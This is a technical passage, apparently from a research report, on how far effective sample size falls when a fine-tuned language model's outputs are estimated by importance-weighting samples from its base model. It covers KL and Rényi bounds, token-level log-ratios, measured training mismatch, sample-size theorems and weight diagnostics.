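The two sides are equal only if every response the tuned model can produce has the same weight. The filtered model meets this condition, so no tuning method can give a higher effective sample size at the same KL divergence. Best-of-N reaches about 74% of this ceiling when N is large. The KL-penalised optimum with a normally distributed reward reaches only the square of the ceiling.

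In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) derive the same ceiling from the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is log E0[w²] and is never smaller than KL. They use it to decide how often to reuse stored agent runs in training. Assuming that KL grows in proportion to the number of updates since a run was collected, they make the run's priority decay exponentially with age. This beat training on fresh runs alone, by 46% on one search task, while the same replay method without the decay did worse than fresh runs. The decay rate is a rough guide at best, because Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty, which would make the ceiling fall faster than exponentially.

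The KL divergence does not set a matching floor on ESS/n. Suppose tuning raises the probability of one response from one in a billion to one in a thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of the others alone. The KL divergence is 0.013 nats, so the ceiling on ESS/n is 98.7%, but the actual ESS/n is 0.1%. The response has a weight of a million. Its term in the KL divergence is the logarithm of that weight, about 14, multiplied by its tuned probability of 0.001. Its term in the mean squared weight is the full million multiplied by 0.001, which is 1,000.

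*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that tuning can exploit this gap when the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare. A model can then reach any average reward at a KL divergence as close to zero as desired, by producing extremely high-scoring responses slightly more often. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi penalty. In its experiments, penalties of higher order kept the tuned model's reward closer to the true one. A penalty of order 2 would also directly limit the loss of ESS, since ESS/n is exp(−D2), where D2 is the Rényi divergence of order 2.

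Research on learning from stored responses has made a similar shift away from KL. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses E1[w], which it calls the coverage coefficient, to measure how well the base model covers a tuned one. This coefficient equals n divided by the population ESS. The paper argues that KL penalties do not control it well enough to prevent overoptimisation. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) also uses coverage coefficients instead of KL in its analysis of best-of-N.

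### How real tuning departs from the formulas

Real training runs don't reach the optimum. The KL-penalised optimum has the lowest possible KL divergence for its average reward, so if two runs earn the same reward at different KL, at least one of them is not optimal. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems and found that runs with a stronger penalty reached the same reward at a lower KL. The least efficient runs used a common but faulty way of computing the penalty that, in effect, imposed no penalty. Since the reward was pass/fail, the two-rate formula above gives an upper limit on the ESS of any of these models. Among runs with the same reward, those with a higher KL also have a lower exp(−KL) ceiling.

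The training method matters too. In 2022, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimise. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still describes this as the general pattern. KL predicts more within a single method. For methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve from the earlier reinforcement learning work, based on the square root of KL, fitted win rates with half the error of a quadratic fit. An evaluator who has measured both ESS and KL for one tuned model can reasonably use KL to guess the ESS at nearby stages of the same run, but has little basis for applying that relation to a model trained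 differently.

Training can also go past the ideal solution and concentrate on fewer responses than the filtered model does. A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model exactly, because that requires the right probability for every passing response. Producing the same passing response every time is much easier. Dymetman demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes three-symbol sequences, which pass if the first and last symbols match. About 35% of the base model's sequences pass. With a very weak penalty, the tuned model gave 99.6% of its probability to a single sequence. Dymetman's figures imply that the base model gives that sequence a probability of at most about 0.18, so ESS/n is at most about 18%, compared with 35% for the filtered model. For real text, ESS/n could fall much further. If 10% of base responses pass but the tuned model always gives the same one, with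 a base probability of one in a million, ESS/n is one in a million instead of 10%.

The assumption of normal rewards has some support. Kwa and colleagues had a Llama 7B chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with a public reward model called Starling. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side. They also searched directly for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored only about 1.9 points above the average, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02, so tuning with this reward model would gain little from favouring such outliers.

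*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for a given average log-weight under the sampling model, a longer upper tail in the log-weights lowers the ESS below its value in the normal case, while a longer lower tail raises it, which helps the evaluator. But the responses that most affect the ESS are hard to observe. At 1.835 nats with a normal reward, the largest contributions to the mean squared weight come from around 3.8 standard deviations above the average, where the base model produces about one response in 16,000. A sample as large as that of Kwa and colleagues would be expected to contain only one such response.

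A modest change in the upper tail can make the normal formula fail. Suppose rewards have an exponential upper tail with mean s, so that each further s of reward makes a response e times rarer. At β = 2s, the KL-penalised optimum exists and its KL divergence is only 0.31 nats. The normal formula gives an ESS/n of 54%, but M(2/β) is infinite, so the population ESS is zero. A real reward has a maximum, which keeps the ESS above zero, but the ESS can still be tiny if the tail is exponential for most of the way to that maximum.

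Errors in the reward can create such a tail. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study an automated judge that scores almost all of the base model's outputs correctly but overrates a small set of bad ones. Like many theorists, they assume that training reaches the KL-penalised optimum, and they call this a simplification. If the bad outputs make up 1% of base responses and tuning raises their share to half, ESS/n is 4%. The judge can appear accurate on a sample of typical responses, so an evaluator who estimates the reward distribution from that sample will probably miss the tail that determines the ESS.

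Supervised fine-tuning on outside text follows none of the three formulas, because the examples come from people or other models and no reward connects the tuned probabilities to the base ones. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that these examples may contain solution structures the model would not reliably produce on its own. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared training methods at equal performance on a new task and found that training on fixed outside responses moved the model further in KL than training on its own responses. The outside data did so even when it included wrong answers for the model to avoid, so the source of the data mattered more than whether it included wrong answers.

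The upper limit from two pass rates still applies, because the "test" can be any feature of a response. If fine-tuning teaches a model to open half of its answers with a phrase that the base model used once in 10,000 answers, then ESS/n is at most 0.04%, or four effective responses per 10,000, whatever else changed.

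## Response length, token-level changes and measured loss of effective samples

Changing a single opening phrase can remove most of the effective sample size (ESS), and so can hundreds of changes too small to notice at any one token. Small changes compound because a response's weight is the product of one probability ratio per token, and longer responses have more tokens.

### Small changes over many tokens

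A token's log-ratio is its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the base model, given the same preceding text. The log-weight of a response with T tokens is the sum of its T log-ratios. Suppose the log-ratios are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s across responses sampled from the base model.

This assumption also fixes their mean. The tuned model's next-token probabilities add up to 1, so each token's ratio averages 1 under the base model. A normal log-ratio satisfies this only if its mean is −s²/2. Over base responses, log w is then normal with

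mean = −Ts²/2

variance = Ts²

The KL divergence is the average log-weight over tuned responses instead of base ones. Going from one to the other multiplies each response's probability by its weight, which raises the mean of a normal log-weight by its variance, from −Ts²/2 to Ts²/2. The mean squared weight is the base average of exp(2 log w), which is exp(−Ts² + 2Ts²). Therefore

KL = Ts²/2

ESS/n = exp(−Ts²)

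As before, ESS/n stands for the population value. The relation ESS/n = exp(−2 KL) also holds for a KL-penalised optimum with normally distributed rewards, because the log-weights are normal in both cases. With s = 0.1, a token's probability typically changes by about a tenth, for example from 0.50 to 0.55. The table gives results for a 500-token response, roughly a page of text.

| s | KL (nats) | ESS/n | Number of tokens that halves ESS/n |
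|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 29% | 277 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.7% | 69 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 in a billion | 17 |

Doubling the size of the token-level changes, s, reduces the effective sample size as much as making the response four times as long. Reasoning models often write several thousand tokens per answer. At 6,500 tokens, even an s of 0.05 leaves one effective sample for every 11 million responses.

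ESS/n can fall exponentially with response length even without a normal distribution. If the tokens are independent, the mean squared weight is the product of the mean squared ratios at each position. With a mean squared ratio of 1.01 at every position, the product over 500 tokens is 145, and ESS/n is again 0.7%.

### The curse of horizon

Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of consecutive decisions. Huang and colleagues apply the term to language models, in which every token is a decision.

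Many training systems avoid the product by weighting each token separately. The blog post *Sequence-level vs. Token-level Importance Sampling in RL for LLMs* explains that this biases the result, because a token's own ratio corrects the choice of that token but doesn't correct for the older model having written the text before it. The bias is small when the two models are close, because a product of ratios near 1 is approximately 1 plus the sum of their differences from 1. This approximation also gets worse as responses get longer. For 500 ratios of 1.01 each, the product is about 145, but the approximation gives 6.

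An evaluator who scores complete responses needs to compute the ESS from the product of the token ratios in each response. Some papers report an ESS computed from single-token ratios, and this ESS can be close to n even when the ESS of whole responses is close to 1.

### Where a tuned model differs from its base

The derivation assumes that all tokens change by similar small amounts, which is not the pattern reinforcement learning produces. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions tuned on problems with checkable answers. The team took the tuned models' solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and computed the base and tuned models' next-token probabilities at every position.

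Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average, is symmetric and can't exceed log 2, or 0.69. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the version tuned with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one tuned with SimpleRL, which restricts changes more tightly. On average, the divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose a little at the end, where the model formats its answer and stops. Individual responses varied a lot, with large changes scattered throughout.

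Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed far more token positions than reinforcement learning did, and the divergence stayed elevated throughout the response. The description "many modest changes" therefore fits supervised fine-tuning better than reinforcement learning.

Two other studies disagree about how much the start of the response matters. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tuned two base models on mathematics problems for 300 updates. The KL divergence between the base and tuned models' next-token distributions peaked at the first two positions and stayed small after that. Tuning raised the probability that Olmo-3-7B opened with "Okay" from 0.14 to 0.65, and the probability that Qwen3-14B opened with "Alright" from 0.04 to 0.58. When the Olmo base model continued an opening written by the tuned model, it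 was about as accurate as the tuned model.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested the same idea on harder problems with Qwen3-4B. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the accuracy gained from tuning. They then let the base model write the response but substituted the tuned model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain, so more than half of the gain depended on token choices after the opening. The tuned model's responses were about 6,500 tokens long, compared with 3,250 for the base model.

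These findings contradict the independence assumption, and the departure from it can raise or lower the ESS. If tuning changed only how often a model uses a certain opening, and both models continued identically from any given start, the later ratios would all equal 1 and ESS/n would be the same for 50 tokens as for 5,000. With the probabilities that Wang and colleagues measured, the two-rate formula from the previous section gives an ESS/n of 32% for Olmo and 12% for Qwen. These are upper limits, because every later difference lowers the ESS further. Differences too small to see on a plot of KL by position can still matter, since an average of 0.001 nats per token totals 5 nats over 5,000 tokens.

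### Why sparse changes can still produce extreme weights

The KL divergence of a whole response is exactly the expected sum of the next-token KL divergences along responses from the tuned model, even if the tokens are not independent (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026). A response in which 98% of positions don't change can therefore have a large KL divergence if the other 2% change enough.

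A 500-token response might have ten positions where the tuned and base models diverge. If tuning independently raises one token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8 at each position, then each position adds 0.83 nats to the KL divergence, for a total of 8.3, and multiplies the mean squared weight by 3.25. ESS/n is then 3.25^−10, or about 1 in 131,000. Meng and colleagues usually found this kind of shift in token probability where the models diverged, with the tuned model preferring a token that the base model already ranked among its top three.

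Zhang and colleagues found that the most likely token changed at 4% of positions, or about 260 positions in a response of 6,500 tokens. The KL from these positions also depends on how much the probabilities shift, which the count doesn't show. If a typical change were from 48–52 to 52–48 between two tokens, the total would be less than 1 nat. If it were from 40–60 to 60–40, the total would be 21 nats, and the exp(−KL) ceiling would put ESS/n below one in a billion.

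The direction of a change matters as much as its size. Suppose that the models differ at one position only:

| Base probability of a token | Tuned probability | Jensen–Shannon divergence | ESS/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 1.1% |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 70% |

In the first row, tuning has made a rare token much more likely. The few base responses that contain it get a weight of 300, so the weights have a long upper tail. In the second row, tuning has nearly eliminated a common token. The responses that contain it get weights near zero, but the others have a weight of only 1.4. A symmetric measure gives both changes the same value.

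The normal formula can therefore err in either direction. In the example with ten positions, where the KL divergence is 8.3 nats, it would give an ESS/n of 1 in 17 million, which is far too low because no single ratio exceeds 4. For the promoted rare token, where the KL divergence is 1.5 nats, it would give 5% instead of 1.1%. Such promotions seem to be uncommon in reinforcement learning. Where the DAPO model diverged noticeably from its base, its most likely token had a base probability below 1% in about 5% of cases, and for SimpleRL there were almost no such cases. But a single promotion greatly reduces the effective sample size, as the first row of the table shows.

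The ESS is also lower when fine-tuning changes the model more on some prompts than on others. If the log-weights are normal and the KL divergence is 1 nat for half of the prompts and 4 nats for the other half, the average is 2.5 nats, as in the second row of the table for 500 tokens, but the pooled ESS/n is 0.07% instead of 0.7%. This is because the prompts with the larger divergence dominate the mean squared weight, which is averaged over all prompts.

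### Effective sample size falls before training collapses

The best measurements of how ESS falls come from reinforcement learning systems that train on slightly old responses. The copy of the model that generates the responses (the sampler) corresponds to the base model, and the copy that learns from them (the trainer) corresponds to the tuned model.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, with responses up to ten updates old and at most 2,048 tokens long. They computed each batch's ESS from whole-response weights. It declined gradually and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the two copies shot up and accuracy dropped sharply only after the collapse. The same sequence occurred with a smaller model on an easier set of mathematics problems. Capping the weights used for learning only delayed the collapse.

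Their remedy was to take smaller steps when the ESS is low. With a common type of optimiser, a rule of thumb sets the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. Huang and colleagues replaced the batch size with the ESS:

learning rate = usual rate × √(ESS/n now ÷ ESS/n with fresh responses)

This and a second technique, which reduces the noise in each update, kept training stable. Accuracy on MATH was 71.6%, compared with 72.0% for training on fresh responses only, and training took about 30% fewer GPU hours.

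In one comparison, a fixed learning rate ten times lower also made training more stable, although the ESS fell to similar levels. Learning was slower and the final accuracy was lower. A low ESS may therefore not cause the collapse by itself. It seems to be dangerous when the trainer also takes large steps, which fits the interpretation of ESS as a measure of noise.

The correction term in their formula includes ESS/n for perfectly fresh responses. This should be 100%, because all weights should be 1. It was 100% in the runs on MATH, but only 55% in runs where the model used software tools and could write up to 12,288 tokens. The two copies of the model had the same parameters, so the likely cause is the small difference between the generation and training software, which adds up over longer responses. The tool-use runs also differed in task and hardware, so length may not be the only reason.

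### Numerical error and outdated parameters

Li, Zhou and Lan, in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured these two sources of mismatch separately. They had the trainer's software score each response a second time using the sampler's old parameters. The log-ratio of each token then splits exactly into two parts:

log-ratio = policy lag + numerical discrepancy

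Policy lag is the difference between the new and old parameters when both are run in the same software, and the numerical discrepancy is the difference between the two programs when both are run with the same parameters.

In one experiment, the sampler stored its parameters as 8-bit numbers to produce a large numerical discrepancy. The discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout training. Summed over long responses, it came to 8.9 nats, enough to change a weight by a factor of about 7,000, although no response was longer than 377 tokens. Training tolerated this well because it used token-level corrections. An evaluator who multiplied the per-token ratios would get badly distorted weights even if the model had not been tuned.

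In runs with Qwen3-0.6B where the sampler kept its initial parameters, the summed policy lag grew by about 0.7 nats per update. At that rate, it would reach about 7 nats after ten updates, and whole-response ESS/n would be about one in a million if the log-weights were normally distributed.

Li, Zhou and Lan tracked the token-level ESS, which falls much more slowly. On Qwen3-1.7B it matched the normal formula at update 10 but dropped below half of the number of tokens at update 11, whereas the formula, applied to the average lag, predicted this drop at update 14. The average lag at update 11 was −0.15 nats per token, for which the formula gives an ESS of 74%. The measured ESS was lower because the lag was concentrated in a few tokens with large ratios.

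Importance sampling stopped working at the same point. For comparison, the researchers trained pairs of models on fresh responses and measured how far apart they ended up by chance, which they called the noise floor. The model trained with importance weights stayed near this floor until update 11 and was 152 times as far away by update 30. Its final accuracy on arithmetic puzzles was 0.5%, compared with 33.4% before training and 57.6% with fresh responses.

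Copying the trainer's parameters to the sampler resets the lag to zero. Li, Zhou and Lan did this whenever token-level ESS/n fell below one half, and combined it with separate corrections for the two kinds of error. Each run needed only one copy in 40 updates, and accuracy averaged 51.9%. Without the copy, two of three runs ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model. The threshold of one half worked in these runs, but the evidence for that exact value comes from one model on one task. The threshold also applies to tokens rather than whole responses. If the mean squared ratio were 2 at each of 20 independent positions, token-level ESS/n would be one half, but whole-response ESS/n would be about one in a million.

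### From a few updates to a finished model

These experiments show that the ESS can collapse within a dozen updates, and that the normal formula can predict the collapse too late. They don't measure the ESS between a base model and a finished tuned model, which are usually much further apart. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 updates, and the model that Zhang and colleagues studied came from update 460. Updates differ in size between runs, so multiplying the loss per update by these numbers would be little more than a guess. Longer curves wouldn't settle the question either, because a computed ESS is never below 1. For the batches of 512 MATH responses that Huang and colleagues used, ESS/n therefore can't fall below about 0.2%.

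Li, Zhou and Lan describe a feedback loop in training in which errors in one update increase the lag, and the larger lag causes more errors in the next update. This loop can't occur in evaluation because the two models being compared are fixed. The weights are just as uneven, but the unevenness doesn't grow. The collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't measure how wrong an evaluator's estimate would be.

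Few papers directly measure KL per response across the full gap, and most published figures describe single tokens. A first-token figure can still set an upper limit on the ESS, because a response's KL divergence is at least that of its first token. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) measured the KL divergence at the first generated token on ordinary user prompts, for models trained to make their failures easier to forecast and for models trained by supervised fine-tuning. The table combines these results with the changed openings above.

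| Models compared | Change at the start of the response | Upper limit on ESS/n |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | Opening rises from 0.14 to 0.65 | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning | Opening rises from 0.04 to 0.58 | 12% |
| Forecastability training | 1.35 nats at the first token | 26% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.44 nats at the first token | 9% |

An evaluator with 10,000 stored responses would have at most 900 to 3,200 effective ones before considering anything after the first few tokens.

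*A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers the rest of the response. It compares Qwen3-1.7B with a version tuned by distillation, in which the model writes responses and learns from a teacher model's probabilities for each token. The log-ratio exceeded 1 nat in absolute value for 7.1% of tokens in base responses and 8.5% in tuned ones. The first figure implies a root-mean-square log-ratio of at least 0.27 per token, above the largest s in the table for 500 tokens. At that length, the normal formula would give practically no effective samples. It probably underestimates the effective sample size here, because many of the log-ratios in base responses were negative, and a long lower tail reduces the effective sample size less than a long upper one. Still, this comparison used ordinary sampling without truncation, so its token probability ratios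 are the ones an evaluator would multiply.

The broadest survey is *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025), which covers 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models. The median KL divergence was 0.40 bits per byte of text, or 0.28 nats. At about four bytes per token, a 500-token text would have a KL divergence of about 550 nats. This figure is extrapolated from running text, so it doesn't estimate the KL divergence on the tuned models' own responses, which may be much smaller. But even if that divergence were a hundred times smaller, the exp(−KL) ceiling would limit the effective sample size to about 0.4% of the samples drawn.

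Such measurements depend heavily on which text is scored. In the runs that Li, Zhou and Lan saw collapse without a fresh copy of the parameters, the next-token KL divergence on the sampler's text stayed within the range of healthy runs. The problem was visible on the trainer's own responses, where about 90% of the KL divergence came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below one in a thousand. The sampler hardly ever produced the text that led to those tokens, so scoring its responses could not show the change. An evaluator who has only base responses would miss such a change for the same reason.

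## How many base samples are enough, and why a small sample can hide the shortfall

If base responses rarely contain the text that tuning changed most, an evaluator can collect more of them. The number needed depends mainly on the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model, which is the average log-weight of the tuned model's responses. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that importance sampling takes roughly exp(KL) samples when those log-weights stay close to their average. Each additional nat of divergence then multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7.

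### The theorem and its proof

Write P0 and P1 for probabilities over the base and tuned models' responses, and let f be a score between 0 and 1. With n = exp(KL + t) base samples, where t is zero or more, the ordinary weighted estimate satisfies

average absolute error ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2 √P1(log w > KL + t/2)

With only n = exp(KL − t) samples, the estimate can fail even when every response scores 1. The correct answer is then 1 and the estimate is the average weight. For any δ between 0 and 1,

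P0(average weight ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P1(log w ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ)

Both bounds become small once t is large compared with the spread of the log-weights around the KL divergence.

To prove the upper bound, Chatterjee and Diaconis drop every response whose weight exceeds a = exp(KL + t/2). On average, this shifts the estimate and the true value by at most √P1(w > a) each, which gives the second term. The remaining weights are at most a, so the mean of (w f)² under the base model is also at most a after the cut. The estimate's variance is then at most a/n = exp(−t/2), and its standard deviation is at most exp(−t/4).

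The lower bound uses a smaller cap, a = exp(KL − t/2). Since the weights average 1 under the base model, each weight exceeds a with probability at most 1/a (Markov's inequality), and the chance that any of the n weights exceeds a is at most n/a = exp(−t/2). If none does, all the sampled responses have weights of at most a. The expected contribution of any group of responses to the average weight is the tuned model's probability of that group. So if the tuned model rarely produces responses with weights this low, the average weight will be far below 1.

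Self-normalised estimates need about as many samples as unnormalised ones. Suppose we draw n = exp(KL − t) samples and score a response 1 if its log w is at most KL − t/2, and 0 otherwise. When the log-weights are concentrated, the tuned model's true average score is close to zero. But with probability at least 1 − exp(−t/2), every sampled response scores 1, so the self-normalised estimate is exactly 1.

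One of their examples can be restated in terms of tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with two options each, and tuning raises the probability of one option from 0.5 to 0.7 at every position. The KL divergence is 8.2 nats, so the threshold is about 3,700 samples. The mean squared weight is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million.

### A KL divergence of 10 nats

If the log-weights are normally distributed and the KL divergence is 10 nats, the formulas from the previous section give log w a variance of 20, with a mean of 10 over tuned responses and −10 over base responses. The threshold is exp(10), or about 22,000 samples.

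Half of the tuned model's probability lies on responses with a log-weight above 10. This threshold is 4.5 standard deviations above the mean log-weight under the base model, which produces such responses about 4 times in a million. A sample of 1,000 base-model responses has a 99.6% chance of containing none of them. In half of samples of this size, the average weight is below about 0.15, although its expected value is 1.

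Even a sample of 22,000 has a 92% chance of containing none of these responses. The table shows how slowly coverage of the rest of the tuned model's distribution grows with sample size.

| Base samples | Weight that one response exceeds, on average | Tuned model's probability above that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 46 | 92% |
| 22,000 | 1,800 | 71% |
| 1 million | 78,000 | 39% |
| 100 million | 3.6 million | 13% |
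| 10 billion | 100 million | 3% |

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) explains why a good estimate needs more samples than the threshold. For a series of increasingly difficult problems, it proves that the average weight converges to 1 if and only if w/n tends to zero, where w is the weight of a response drawn from the tuned model and n is the number of base samples. So n must be much larger than the weights of nearly all tuned responses, whereas exp(KL) is only a typical weight. If the log-weights are normally distributed, log n must exceed the KL divergence by many standard deviations. Exceeding it by just two already takes 170 million samples here.

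The theorem is therefore much more useful for judging scale than for choosing a sample size. In this case, the upper bound requires about 2 × 10^15 samples to guarantee an average error below 0.1, while the ordinary variance formula guarantees the same accuracy with 5 × 10^10. Chatterjee and Diaconis state that they did not try to find the best constants, and Cérou, Héas and Rousset (2022), in *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals*, warn that the bounds are inaccurate for practical sample sizes.

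### Why the variance criterion asks for more

The variance of the average weight is the chi-square divergence divided by n. If the KL divergence is 10 nats and the log-weights are normal, the chi-square divergence is about exp(20). Reducing the standard error to 1 then takes 485 million samples, which is 22,000 times the KL threshold.

Half of that mean squared weight comes from responses with a log-weight above 30. The tuned model produces these only about 4 times in a million, so leaving them out would change the average of a score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.000004. They add so much to the variance because the rare base sample that contains one has an enormous error.

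Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, treats a small mean squared error as sufficient for success but not necessary. The argument starts from the fact that, however uneven n normalised weights are, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most log n and their chi-square divergence is at most n − 1. A KL estimate from 1,000 self-normalised base samples therefore can't exceed about 6.9 nats, even if the true value is 500. If the tuned model's KL divergence from the base model is well above log n, then with probability at least one half, either the average weight is clearly too high or the KL estimate is clearly wrong.

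The chi-square version of this result requires about as many samples as the chi-square divergence, but the score that would be estimated badly with fewer samples is the weight itself, which has no practical upper limit. An evaluator estimating how often a common behaviour occurs doesn't need accuracy for a score like that.

The weights can have infinite variance even when the KL divergence is small. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) illustrates this with two exponential distributions whose means differ by a factor of three. Reweighting samples from the narrower distribution to the wider one gives weights with infinite variance, although the KL divergence is only 0.9 nats. The estimate still converges, but its typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 1,000 times as many samples.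 In the paper's simulations, the average weight still made large jumps after 100,000 draws.

Cérou and colleagues construct a family of cases in which one large weight dominates the variance but contributes little to the average. An example is the response from an earlier section whose probability tuning raised from one in a billion to one in a thousand. It cut ESS/n to 0.1%, but missing it shifts the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most 0.001.

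The variance does matter, however, to an evaluator who is looking for that response. Chatterjee and Diaconis have a separate result for estimating a behaviour's probability to within a small percentage of its true value. The threshold then depends on the KL divergence of the tuned model's responses *that show the behaviour*, relative to all base responses. For the one-in-a-billion response, this divergence is 20.7 nats, so the threshold is a billion samples.

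The two criteria agree in some problems. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, studied methods for sampling rare events in physical systems with little random noise. As the noise decreased, the required sample size grew at the same rate under both criteria, though the variance analysis needed stronger assumptions for one of the methods. The two criteria also agree for the pass/fail filter, where both require about 1/p samples.

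### A new behaviour that the sample misses

The KL threshold can also be far too low. Suppose the tuned model shows a certain behaviour in half of its responses, the base model shows it in one in 100,000, and the relative probabilities of all other responses stay the same. Responses with the behaviour then have a weight of 50,000, and all others 0.5.

The KL divergence is 5.1 nats, which gives a threshold of about 160 samples, but a sample of that size has only a 0.2% chance of including the behaviour. The theorem's condition fails here because the tuned model's log-weights are either 10.8 or −0.7, never near their average. The condition from Beh and colleagues gives the right answer. Half of the tuned responses have a weight of 50,000, so the number of base samples must be much larger than 50,000.

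With 1,000 base responses, there is a 99% chance that none shows the behaviour. In that case, every weight is 0.5 and the computed ESS is 1,000, the highest possible value, while the population ESS is 0.04. The self-normalised estimate of the behaviour's frequency is zero, and dividing by the total weight doubles the estimated frequency of everything else, so the tuned model appears identical to the base model.

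In the remaining 1% of samples, the behaviour usually appears once. That one response holds 99% of the total weight, so the computed ESS falls to about 1 and the estimated frequency rises from 0 to 0.99. To estimate the true value of 0.5 to within about 0.08, the evaluator would need about a million base responses, which would contain about ten instances of the behaviour.

How likely tuning is to produce such a change depends on the method. Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward has difficulty amplifying behaviour that the model never samples. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model first trained on examples of a correct derivation quickly reached about 85% exact matches, while the unmodified model stalled near 10% because it rarely sampled the complete reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on outside examples doesn't have this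 difficulty. A very long reinforcement learning run could also sample a one-in-100,000 behaviour often enough to reinforce it.

### Testing the diagnostics on both cases

The table gives typical results for 1,000 base responses. The values for the tuned samples are exact averages, which a sample would approximate.

| Diagnostic | Samples needed | KL of 10 nats | New behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed ESS | Base | About 4 | 1,000 |
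| Estimated standard error of the average weight | Base | 0.08 (actual error 0.85) | 0 (actual error 0.5) |
| Largest weight's share | Base | About 50% | 0.1% |
| Pareto tail index | Base | Well above 1 | No tail to fit |
| Average weight | Base | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Average log-weight | Tuned | 10 | 5.1 |
| Share of responses with a weight of 1,000 or more | Tuned | 75% | 50% |

In the 10-nat case, the computed ESS of 4 is far above the population ESS of 0.000002, but it is still so low that nobody would trust the estimate. The estimated standard error is more dangerous because it makes the estimate look accurate.

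Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this problem is general. Suppose an evaluator keeps sampling until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. For any given tolerance, the evaluator will probably stop within a fixed number of samples that is the same for every pair of models. The number of samples required has no such limit, so the check can't be reliable. This result matters more in principle than in practice, because the limit for a tolerance of 0.1 is about 2 × 10^303 samples. But they also simulated the example with 100 two-way choices, and the estimated standard deviation stayed misleadingly small over much of the range up to a million samples. They suspected that self-normalised checks have the same weakness but had no proof. The computed ESS is a self-normalised check, and it fails completely in the new-behaviour case.

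Their replacement is the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples of the same size. They suggest accepting a sample size when this average falls below a threshold such as 1%. They prove that the share must become small if the estimate is accurate. An evaluator needs the converse, that a small share implies an accurate estimate, and this holds only under extra conditions. Their proof of the converse covers large systems whose weights are exponential in some bounded quantity, as they are for a KL-penalised optimum with a bounded reward, and it excludes abrupt transitions between the two distributions. They also give a counterexample, with the same structure as the new-behaviour case, in which every weight is 1/2 except that of one outcome, which the sample almost never contains.

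The largest share works well when the weights are uneven throughout. Geffner and Domke (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*, reweighted samples between normal distributions with up to 1,000 dimensions. With 100 dimensions or more, the two largest weights held almost all of the total, whether they drew 10 samples or 1,000. At 100 dimensions, the KL divergence in their setup works out to about 18 nats, which puts the threshold around 100 million samples, so going from 10 to 1,000 makes little difference. But the largest share and the ESS bound each other, so an evaluator who already has the ESS learns little more from the share.

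Vehtari and colleagues look at the shape of the upper tail instead. They fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights, 95 out of 1,000. Its shape parameter k describes how heavy the tail is. The variance is finite if k is below 0.5, and the mean is finite if k is below 1. In their simulations, estimates with smoothed weights remained useful up to a k of about 0.7. A later version of the rule lowers this limit for small samples to 1 − 1/log10(n), or 0.67 for 1,000 responses. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) applies this later version.

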